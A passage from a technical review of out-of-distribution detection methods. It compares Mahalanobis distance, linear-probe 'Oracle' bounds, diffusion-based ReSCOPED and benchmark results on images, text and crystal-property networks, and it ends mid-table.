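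To find out why Mahalanobis distance fails, Li and colleagues also tested it on a reduced set of features. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the ID and outlier features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. Let $A_M$ be the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, $A_P$ its AUROC on the reduced features, and $A_O$ that of the Oracle. The error then splits into three parts:

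$$1 - A_M = \underbrace{(1 - A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_O - A_P)}_{\text{other}}$$

Selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle. Most of the avoidable error in these two models came from directions that did not help separate the outliers.

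A developer would need the outliers to make this selection, and selecting for one kind of outlier can worsen detection of another. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse.

### Why ID data cannot identify the useful directions

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) explains the problem for a simple case. Suppose ID and outlier features have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by a vector $\Delta$. For a given set of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance then depends only on the length of the scaled shift, $\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert$. Its direction doesn't matter, because a detector fitted to ID data has no information about where the outliers lie.

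Suppose there are 100 independent features with variance 1, and the outliers differ from the ID data only by a shift of 3 in one feature. A linear classifier trained on the outliers can learn to use that feature alone and reach an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 100 features, and random variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift, so its AUROC is about 0.67. Keeping only ten features would raise that to about 0.85 if they included the shifted one, and lower it to 0.5 if they didn't.

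Some detectors are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only ID data. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, subtracts an input's distance to the ID data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. Li and colleagues found that this method and ViM gave little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD with vision transformers, though they helped with ResNets.

Another approach gives less weight to directions in which ID features hardly vary, since the inverse covariance magnifies deviations there. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats every direction equally. At every step, the resulting model fitted the ID features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Balachandran found that a similar change usually helped on other data.

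This does not work for every network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested detectors that use only some of the directions. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of them. One vision transformer gave its best results mainly with low-variance directions, which the identity matrix gives less weight.

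### Larger networks and misplaced confidence

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, so fewer outliers should be indistinguishable from ID data. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks and found that the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly. It was still above 5% with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the Oracle on every network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that, on another difficult set, every detector tested on supervised networks accepted most outliers as ID at the usual threshold.

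The argument also applies to detectors that use logits. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network's low confidence in any one label can be reasonable. Logit-based scores separated these in-distribution (ID) photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were about as confident on images of striped textures as on ID images, and the same scores separated the two no better than chance.

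Better estimates of uncertainty do not solve this problem. Bayesian methods and ensembles aim to measure how uncertain a network's weights are, given the limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks as developers collect more in-distribution data, but the network can still encounter unfamiliar classes.

Some of the evidence for overlapping features is weaker. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as outliers. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. They attribute the low score to dogs' features overlapping almost entirely with cats', but they show the overlap in a two-dimensional plot, and a classifier trained on all the features might still have separated the two animals.

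### Adding a class for everything else

If the network's classes cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this by training a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-100 classes, with keyboards and porcupines as the in-distribution classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested the network on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes.

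The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. To compare results across all the classes, Li and colleagues measured similarity with BERT, a language model, so the measure reflects what the classes mean more than what the images look like. They concluded that the method works only when the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers.

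The experiment is a harsh test because two classes are a poor sample of everything else. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a binary classifier trained with millions of varied photographs, and it caught most outliers from new collections, though not those that resembled its ID classes. Training on more varied outliers can therefore help the method detect outliers well beyond those that closely match its training examples.

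Li and colleagues still consider adding a class the most natural way to correct the mismatch, provided its examples represent the outliers expected in deployment. They doubt this is realistic for problems such as autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar object may be different. They also call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. A feature classifier estimates this probability, but only for the outlier distribution it was trained on.

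Their advice also depends on how developers want the network to handle blurred or otherwise altered ID images. In one test, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such images by more than 10%, apparently because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs. Adding a feature classifier to a frozen network avoids this loss of accuracy because it doesn't change the network's predictions.

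### Is the Oracle really an upper limit?

Li and colleagues describe the Oracle as a "proxy" for the best possible feature-based detector. Elsewhere they claim more strongly that no detection method can reduce the Oracle's remaining error. Only the weaker description is justified, because a linear classifier can show that the features contain information but can also miss information that is there.

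Mahalanobis distance, for example, is a quadratic function of the features and can separate groups that no linear classifier can. Suppose 100 independent features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs and 3 for outliers. Both groups have the same centre, so a linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5. The squared distance from the centre averages 100 for ID inputs and 900 for outliers, which separates them almost perfectly. Even for linear classifiers, the Oracle's score is only an estimate, because a classifier trained on a limited sample may not find the best weights.

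The Oracle also uses only one layer. Each layer of a network is computed from the one before it, so information can disappear on the way to the second-to-last layer but cannot be added. Defenders of feature-based detection have several results that support looking elsewhere in the network:

- *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that adding intermediate layers improved its detector on every dataset. Nearest-neighbour distance also improved, but relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes got worse.
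- *Catalyst* (2026) uses statistics of each feature channel from before the network averages it over the image. Adjusting existing scores with these statistics improved detection.
- *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that the final layer of an image encoder was not the best one for medical images, where fine texture was especially informative.

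However, replacing the final layer with a single earlier one is not a reliable solution. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that most of its networks detected outliers best at the final layer, and that any gains from another single layer were small and inconsistent. The evidence is stronger for combining layers, as the best detector in OpenMIBOOD did. An Oracle trained on several layers would give a better estimate of how well outliers can be detected from a network's features, but it would have more weights and so need more examples.

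Janiak and colleagues offer a different reply, which is that ID data can help tune a distance score. They divide each feature vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the features stay as they are, and with $\beta = 1$ every vector has length 1. To choose $\beta$, they measure the number of directions in which neighbouring ID feature vectors vary, and how quickly the variance within ID classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. They multiply the two and look for a turning point in the product as $\beta$ changes.

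Across twelve networks and five outlier datasets, this reduced the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 37.2% to 35.3%. Always setting $\beta$ to 1 gave 36.0%. The result was often close to that of the best $\beta$ chosen using the outliers, but choosing one number is a much more limited use of outliers than training a classifier on them. The best $\beta$ also varied widely between outlier datasets, which fits Li and colleagues' view that no single distance measure suits all outliers.

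### When a gap comes from the benchmark

A mistake in the test can also produce a large gap between an Oracle and an ordinary detector. Balachandran found such a mistake in a benchmark of scanned documents, which treated memos as outliers although the network had learned to classify them and the detector had been fitted to them as ID data. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326. A linear classifier using the same inputs scored 1.000 because the network had learned to separate memos from other documents.

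Balachandran then removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network. The detector's AUROC rose to 0.911 and the linear classifier's fell slightly to 0.985, so the gap shrank from 0.67 to 0.07.

One rule for detecting this mistake flags a benchmark if the linear classifier scores at least 0.95 and the better of two ordinary detectors scores below 0.65. In a test that deliberately introduced the mistake on CIFAR images, the rule identified 18 of 20 contaminated cases and raised one false alarm in 32 clean ones.

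Balachandran applied the same rule to 24 standard pairs of ID and outlier datasets. It flagged only one, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. That pair had no contamination, but the linear classifier reached 0.953 and the best detector only 0.635, so a valid test can also produce a large gap. This kind of contamination also should not explain Li and colleagues' results on ImageNet-OOD, because that dataset excludes the classes the networks were trained on.

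The gaps in Balachandran's other clean tests were mostly modest, close to zero for some far-OOD data and usually between 0.02 and 0.10 for near-OOD data. Many of these figures compare a linear classifier with detectors that used different inputs, so they measure the value of outlier examples less directly than the CIFAR result does.

### Materials for which almost nothing worked

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) applied the same kind of diagnosis to graph neural networks that predict the properties of crystals. These networks represent a material as atoms connected to their neighbours. They output a number, such as a refractive index, so they have no class probabilities to use in a softmax baseline.

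The benchmark has five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 rules for dividing the materials. A rule might separate materials with oxygen from those without, or cubic crystals from non-cubic ones. The larger group becomes the ID data and the smaller group the outliers. Yu and colleagues removed groups with fewer than 50 materials, which left 264 combinations. They trained nearly all of the networks three times.

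Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors fitted only to in-distribution (ID) data and two classifiers, called probes, trained on labelled ID materials and outliers. One probe is a logistic regression, and the other is a small neural network with two hidden layers. Both were evaluated by five-fold cross-validation, in which a classifier trains on four-fifths of the examples and is tested on the remaining fifth, repeating until every fifth has been tested. The training and test outliers therefore came from the same group, so the researchers treat the probes as diagnostic tools rather than deployable detectors.

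| Method | Mean AUROC | Share of settings above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training example | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Normalizing flow | 0.520 | 9.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.543 | 16.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.542 | 15.5% |

Cosine similarity was the best of the 15 detectors on average, ahead of the much more complex normalizing flow. Among the probes, the neural network did no better than logistic regression. The simple methods matched the complex ones because both performed poorly. Even when trained on examples of the test outliers, the probes were only slightly better than chance on average.

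The probes were almost perfect in a few settings, which the averages don't show. Yu and colleagues explain the pattern with a "bottleneck dichotomy". A task has a method bottleneck if the linear probe scores at least 0.55 and beats the mean of the 15 detectors by at least 0.05, which suggests that the detectors fail to use information in the features. It has an encoder bottleneck if the probe scores below 0.55, which suggests that the network has not kept the information.

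| Property predicted | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

The evidence for a method bottleneck depends partly on which detector the probe is compared with. The probe beat cosine similarity by only 0.031 for the refractive index and 0.040 for the shear modulus. Both tasks would count as "mixed" under the paper's rule if cosine similarity were the comparison. Even on these two tasks, the linear probe was clearly better than chance in fewer than 30% of settings. In seven of the eight settings where it scored above 0.97, the groups differed in whether they contained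 oxygen or a halogen such as chlorine.

Yu and colleagues suggest a physical explanation. A material's refractive index depends strongly on its elements, so a network has to keep information about them. Its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, depends mainly on average bond stiffness and density, so a network can discard most other details. The neural-network probe also found almost nothing on the three encoder-bottleneck tasks, so the linear probe is less likely to have missed a curved boundary. The phonon result is less certain because its tests averaged only about 100 outliers, while some networks produced 256 features.

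At least one of the outlier groups probably doesn't match its definition. As the paper defines them, the "cubic" and "high-symmetry" rules select exactly the same crystals, so they should give similar results. For the shear modulus, however, one network's reported error was 75% higher on the outliers than on ID materials under the cubic rule, but 3% lower under the high-symmetry rule. This difference is far larger than the variation between training runs.

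Such a mistake could also look like an encoder bottleneck. If some materials were assigned to the wrong groups, the probes would score near chance and the network would predict both groups about equally well. The bulk-modulus results fit this pattern. Under the halogen rule, the error for bulk modulus was 0.060 on ID materials and 0.059 on outliers, while the same network design's error for shear modulus rose from 0.071 on ID materials to 0.266 on outliers. The physical explanation may still be correct, but someone would need to check the groups before concluding that the networks discarded the information.

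Even correctly built groups may not be unusual to the network. Yu and colleagues warn that rule-based splits are "not automatically OOD". In several settings, the high-symmetry crystals were closer to the average ID composition than a random sample of ID materials was.

They therefore also compared each detector's AUROC with how much the network's prediction error increased on the outliers. The error was higher on outliers in 153 of the 264 settings. In those settings, cosine similarity's AUROC was about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the error, and the size of the increase accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC. Developers can't use this relationship to decide in advance whether to trust a detector, because measuring the increase requires outliers with known properties.

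In the other 111 settings, the network predicted the outliers at least as accurately as the ID materials, so a laboratory would lose little if a detector accepted them. Yang and colleagues distinguish detecting new classes from detecting inputs on which a model will fail. A laboratory choosing which materials to synthesise cares mostly about failures. Yu and colleagues tested how well eight of the detectors find failures by discarding the predictions for the materials each detector rated most unusual. On a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is as good as discarding the worst predictions first, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

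## Simple distance scores on frozen pretrained models

On the crystal benchmark, the choice of detector hardly mattered because the features contained so little information about the outliers. The choice might also matter little when a network's features are good enough for any reasonable score to separate the outliers. A developer could then freeze a large pretrained network and fit a mean and a covariance to its features on unlabelled ID data.

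Barkley and colleagues argue that modern networks are approaching this point. They compared the label-free Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, their own diffusion-based detector, on 59 combinations of a frozen network and a detection task. As the networks grew, the two detectors' results became almost equal.

### Earlier results with simple scores

*Back to the Basics* (Kuan and Mueller, 2022) recommended scoring an image by its average distance to its nearest neighbours among the training images, measured in the features of an ordinary image classifier. Sun and colleagues had proposed nearly the same score a few months earlier, using the distance to the $k$-th neighbour instead of the average.

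Kuan and Mueller trained a ResNet-50 and a more accurate Swin Transformer, and the main scores performed more similarly on the Swin Transformer. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the AUROCs of the softmax baseline, nearest-neighbour distance and two versions of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 on the ResNet and from 0.91 to 0.96 on the Swin Transformer. The choice of score still mattered on the better network, where an isolation forest, which flags feature vectors that a few random splits can separate from the rest, scored about 0.6, as it did on the ResNet.

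These networks had been trained on the ID classes. In *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023) instead froze networks trained on large general collections and tried two simple scores on each. The first was the top logit of a linear classifier that recognises the ID classes, where a low value suggests an outlier. They call this classifier a linear probe, but unlike a feature classifier, it is trained only on ID data. The second was the distance to the nearest class mean.

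The gap between the two scores depended on the features and on the kind of outlier. For the easier outliers, which came from a different image source, the linear classifier's average AUROC was about 14 points higher than the other score's with features from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, but 1 point lower with CLIP's better features. For outliers that were new classes from the same source, the linear classifier led by about 14 points with the ImageNet features and by 9 points with CLIP's.

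Vojíř and colleagues therefore combined the scores in a detector called GROOD, which fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to each ID class's scores. It had a near-perfect AUROC on several standard tests but did poorly on some narrow ones. When six digits from the house-number photographs were ID and the other four were outliers, it reached 76.1%, compared with 97.1% for a network trained on the ID digits. The photographs often show neighbouring digits, and CLIP's features respond to all of them. On the hardest test with aircraft variants, GROOD reached 54.2%, compared with 82.3% for a network trained on the ID aircraft.

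### How the two detectors compute their scores

The label-free Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the ID features. Barkley and colleagues add $\lambda = 0.0001$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to keep its inverse stable.

ReSCOPED looks at the shape of the ID density $p(z)$ around an input. Density alone can mislead, because in a space with many dimensions the densest point may be one where samples almost never fall. ReSCOPED uses the gradient of the log density, $g(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, and compares its squared length with the curvature of the log density:

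$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z\, g(z)\big)}$$

The numerator and the denominator have the same average over the ID data. If the features are $d$ independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then $g(z) = -z$ and $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$. A typical ID vector has a squared length close to $d$, so its $T$ is close to 1. The density is highest at the exact centre, but $T$ is 0 there, so ReSCOPED would flag a point that Mahalanobis distance would rate as perfectly normal.

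In practice, nobody knows $p(z)$, so ReSCOPED estimates what it needs:

1. Train a small diffusion model to remove noise from ID features. The model's output gives an estimate of $g$.
2. For a new input, compute $g$ at a fixed, low noise level.
3. Estimate the curvature from a single random direction $v$. The average of $v^\top (\nabla g)\, v$ over such directions equals the trace, so one direction gives a cheap but noisy estimate.
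4. Compare $T$ with a smoothed histogram of its values on ID data. An unusually low value counts as evidence of an outlier, as does an unusually high one.

If the ID features followed a single Gaussian, with any covariance, $T$ would itself be a scaled squared distance:

$$T(z) = \frac{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-2} (z-\mu)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

The diffusion model's score would differ from Mahalanobis distance mainly by giving even more weight to directions with little variance. The diffusion model can therefore add the most where the features form several clusters or curved shapes that one covariance matrix describes badly.

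Mahalanobis distance takes one pass through the frozen network. ReSCOPED adds one pass through a diffusion model and one derivative calculation, while most earlier diffusion detectors in the comparison needed between 10 and 10,000 passes. The two methods are closer in size. For the 2,560 features of the language model Qwen3-4B, the inverse covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance has about 6.6 million entries, which is not much smaller than ReSCOPED's 8-million-parameter model. The larger practical difference is that ReSCOPED requires training a network and choosing more settings.

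One of those settings, the noise level, came from a test that separated house numbers from celebrity faces. Both datasets also appear in the main comparison, so ReSCOPED had slight help from outlier data. This probably made little difference, since a wide range of noise levels worked about equally well across the 59 combinations.

### Results on images

The image networks come from the DINO family, which is trained on unlabelled images. Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED both averaged above 0.97 across six pairings of small-image datasets with every size of DINOv3. On the hardest pairing, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, both detectors scored 0.864 with the small network. With the large network, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.970 and ReSCOPED scored 0.969.

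Most of the improvement over earlier diffusion detectors came from the features. SCOPED, the predecessor of ReSCOPED, applied the same ratio directly to images and scored 0.477 on that pairing, slightly below chance. But a larger network did not always help. With house numbers as the outliers for CIFAR-10, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one.

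Scores this close to 1 leave little room for detectors to differ, so Barkley and colleagues added a harder test. The ID data were 200 ImageNet classes, and the outliers were photographs of other objects from SSB-hard and NINCO, two near-OOD datasets. The table gives AUROC:

| DINOv3 size | SSB-hard: Mahalanobis | SSB-hard: ReSCOPED | NINCO: Mahalanobis | NINCO: ReSCOPED | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
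| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.005 |

Neither detector was close to perfect with the large network, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain why the gap closed. But Mahalanobis distance was ahead with the small network and ReSCOPED was ahead with the base one. A gap that changes sign can be small at one size by coincidence, and three networks from one family are not enough to rule that out.

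Frozen features also did well on a task where earlier researchers had considered supervised fine-tuning important. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the frozen large DINOv3 model, close to the results of fine-tuned networks.

### Results on text

For text, Barkley and colleagues averaged a language model's activations over all tokens in each input and gave the average to both detectors. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, and its outliers are requests that the assistant has no function for. The SST test uses sentences from film reviews as in-distribution data and text from other collections as outliers.

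| Frozen model | CLINC150: Mahalanobis | CLINC150: ReSCOPED | SST: Mahalanobis | SST: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On SST, ReSCOPED trailed Mahalanobis distance by 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model, but the gap shrank to 0.002 with the largest, almost entirely because ReSCOPED improved. Mahalanobis distance did best with BERT, the oldest model in the table. On CLINC150, the two detectors were already level with the smallest Qwen3, and the larger models improved both.

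The results favour the simple score even without the argument about scale. Across the image and text tables, Mahalanobis distance was never more than 0.04 behind ReSCOPED, but ReSCOPED was sometimes more than 0.15 behind Mahalanobis distance. A developer choosing between them before knowing the quality of the features would have risked less with Mahalanobis distance. Barkley and colleagues had developed ReSCOPED, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result.

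Example outliers could still improve detection. An older method in the same results fine-tunes BERT to separate ID text from an auxiliary collection, then measures Mahalanobis distance over 12 layers. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of that distance from 0.767 to 0.812 on CLINC150 and from 0.933 to 0.970 on SST. The fine-tuned BERT also beat both label-free detectors on the much larger Qwen3-4B on SST, but not on CLINC150, so neither better features nor example outliers gave the best result on both datasets.

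Either label-free detector could screen requests to a language model. The activations are available once the model has read the prompt, so a system can refuse or redirect an unfamiliar request before the model generates any output. In a demonstration with Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED's score was unstable over the first few tokens and became more reliable as it averaged over more of the request.

### Other detectors and other networks

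The main limitation, which Barkley and colleagues acknowledge, is that they compared only two kinds of detector. Two scores can converge while others remain far behind. Janiak and colleagues tested more scores on ImageNet, including on three sizes of a vision transformer with similar training. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over five outlier datasets:

| Detector | Small | Base | Large |
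|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 57.2 | 53.7 | 44.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 53.8 | 47.7 | 34.3 |
| Highest logit | 44.4 | 40.7 | 29.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 51.0 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 44.9 | 37.6 | 26.9 |
| ViM | 41.2 | 36.1 | 25.0 |

Every detector improved with network size. The last three, which all use the covariance of the features, were nearly level on the two larger networks. But the gap between the best and worst detectors grew from 16 points to almost 20, because the softmax baseline improved less than the others. These networks had also been trained on ImageNet's labels, unlike the frozen DINOv3. On DINOv2, an earlier network in the same family as DINOv3, the detectors still ranged from 28.9% for ViM to 44.9% for the softmax baseline, with Mahalanobis distance at 33.8%. Li and colleagues had likewise found that ordinary detectors did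 worse than their Oracle on the largest DINOv2, where the Oracle still had an error above 5%.

The choice of network matters at least as much. Janiak and colleagues found that the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% across 22 networks. A network that is newer or more accurate on the ID classes doesn't necessarily have features that suit a distance score. One network that classified 85.5% of ImageNet correctly accepted 40.2% of the outliers, while another that classified only 78.5% correctly accepted 35.7%.

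Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced some of these differences to the lengths of the feature vectors. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of the outliers with a SwinV2 network and 31.3% with a slightly less accurate vision transformer. If the features in a class were Gaussian, their squared lengths would cluster around

$$\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the class mean. They did so roughly for the vision transformer, but SwinV2's lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. As a result, long vectors tended to get high outlier scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the input was an outlier. This also explains why Mahalanobis distance can miss a plain black image, which produces weak activations and so a short vector.

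Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the means and the covariance. This scaling improved results consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. Janiak and colleagues found exceptions, including two of the transformers in the table above. Scaling raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% for the base transformer and from 25.3% to 28.2% for the large one, but lowered it from 51.0% to 41.6% for the small one.

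Even with a strong network, someone must also choose which layer's features to use. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the best depth for Mahalanobis distance varies substantially between domains and between kinds of outlier. Choosing the layer well may require example outliers, which a label-free detector is not supposed to need.

### Outliers that resemble the pretraining data

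Web images used for pretraining probably include many objects that a benchmark later presents as outliers. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested how this familiarity affects detection. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained a new last layer to recognise the classes of a smaller dataset, and used held-out ImageNet photographs as outliers. The pretraining data did not include those photographs but did include many of the same kinds of object.

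The effect depended on whether the network was pretrained with labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the softmax baseline detected the familiar outliers with an AUROC of 95.8% on a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, but only 69.4% on MoCo v2, a ResNet-50 pretrained without them. On unfamiliar scenes, the two networks were within 3 points of each other. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the baseline's AUROC for familiar outliers on MoCo v2 fell to 49.2%. The energy score's AUROC was 34.9%, which means it usually rated the outliers as more normal than the ID images.

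Miyai and colleagues attribute this to where the familiar outliers lie in feature space. Pretraining with labels pulls images of the same class together, so the familiar outliers form compact groups away from the regions that the new last layer assigns to ID classes. Pretraining without labels leaves them scattered, and some fall inside those regions. CLIP had the same weakness as the models pretrained without labels.

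Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem because it does not use the boundaries between ID classes. Applied directly to the frozen features, it scored above 99.9% on every CIFAR test with familiar outliers, even with MoCo v2. However, CIFAR's images are enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels and the ImageNet outliers are much sharper, so the high scores may reflect the difference in sharpness. In a fairer test with Caltech's object photographs as ID data, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 96.2% and 98.6%, while the softmax baseline scored between 85.4% and 98.6%.

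Contamination of the pretraining data is therefore a stronger objection to scores that use a classifier's output than to the distance scores that Barkley and colleagues tested, but it still limits how far their results generalise. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, so it has probably learned features that describe the animals and objects in public outlier datasets. Those features may make the outliers easy to separate. DINOv3 might lack such features for a new kind of microscope image, and a test on familiar photographs would not reveal that.

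### Networks trained on one kind of image

Many deployed networks are trained on narrower data than DINOv3. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides, satellite images or photographs of food, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Every slide in a collection may share the same stain and magnification, so these properties cannot help the network tell the classes apart. Training therefore does not encourage the network to retain them, even though they would distinguish a slide from a satellite image.

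The features then vary along very few directions. Yang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and is lower if the spread is uneven. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six types of colon tissue, their effective rank was 5.2. Six of the eight datasets showed a similar collapse. In the other two, of rocks and household waste, the images within each class were so varied that the features still varied along many more directions.

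Mahalanobis distance should cope with this in principle, since it magnifies deviations in directions where ID features hardly vary. But the network suppresses those directions for outliers too, and the constant $\lambda$ limits the magnification to a factor of $1/\lambda$, so a small enough deviation stays small. Still, in 38 of 40 tests, outliers had more energy outside the main directions than ID images did, so some of the signal survives. A feature classifier trained on suitable outliers might learn to use that difference, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

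Their remedy, teacher-guided training, changes how the network learns:

1. Run each training image through a frozen DINOv2, the teacher, to get its features $u$.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. This leaves a vector $r$ that describes the image's style, texture and other properties unrelated to its class.
3. Train the new network to recognise the classes and, through an extra output $h(z)$, to predict the direction of $r$:

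$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + 1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, r\big)$$

4. Discard the teacher and the extra output, and apply any post-hoc detector to the network's features.

The table shows the results for Mahalanobis distance as percentages, averaged over the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers.

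| Features | Other domains: FPR95 | Other domains: AUROC | Unseen classes: FPR95 | Unseen classes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55 | 91.21 | 70.12 | 72.35 |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.94 | 95.57 | 59.07 | 77.57 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30 | 91.36 | 68.30 | 72.69 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned and teacher-guided | 21.46 | 91.99 | 64.17 | 73.97 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09 | 99.63 | 81.21 | 62.31 |

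Frozen DINOv2 features were almost perfect for recognising images from another domain, but ordinary fine-tuning removed much of that ability. A developer who only needs to detect such images could skip the new training method and run the frozen network alongside the diagnostic one, though each image would then need a second forward pass.

The same frozen features performed worst at detecting unseen classes within a domain. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of class information, but DINOv2's features support accurate classification on ImageNet, so they may contain this information in directions that Mahalanobis distance does not emphasise. Model size may also have contributed, since the study used the smallest DINOv2, and the small DINOv3 was also weak on ImageNet's near-OOD data. Di Salvo and colleagues found a similar result with general-purpose features on skin lesions.

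Teacher-guided training improved the ResNet-50 on both kinds of outlier without any examples of them. It helped a fine-tuned DINOv2 much less, probably because the student and the teacher started with the same features. Even the detector that did best on unseen classes would be hard to use in a clinic, because catching 95% of the images from those classes would mean rejecting 59% of ordinary images.

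## Large image benchmarks and the softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax baseline in 2016, and researchers have been publishing more complicated detectors ever since. Developers usually introduce a detector with a comparison they designed themselves, on networks and outliers that may suit it. Standardised benchmarks run many detectors on the same networks and outliers, so they measure more reliably how much the added complexity has helped. The best detectors beat the baseline, sometimes by a wide margin on far-OOD images but usually by a small one on near-OOD images. Which detector is best depends on the outliers, the network and how the network was trained.

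### How OpenOOD fixes the comparison

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts 35 methods into a single code base. They used one network design for each ID dataset, such as ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and divided the outliers into near-OOD and far-OOD sets. When a method had an adjustable setting, they tried the five most common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on a separate validation set. This kept them from tuning one method much more than the rest.

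In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues no longer allowed the outliers used for training or validation to share classes with the test outliers, as some training outliers had in the first version. They also trained each method three times, except on the full ImageNet, whereas the 2022 results came from single runs.

The results for outlier exposure show how much these rules matter. In 2022, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 76.4%, about ten points below the softmax baseline. Its training outliers were all of TinyImageNet, which includes some of CIFAR-10's classes. Version 1.5 replaced them with 597 ImageNet classes chosen to avoid overlap, and outlier exposure reached 94.8%, almost seven points above the baseline.

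### How far the baseline trails

The table compares the softmax baseline in version 1.5 with the best post-hoc detector on each group of outliers. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| ID data | Near-OOD: softmax | Near-OOD: best post-hoc | Far-OOD: softmax | Far-OOD: best post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
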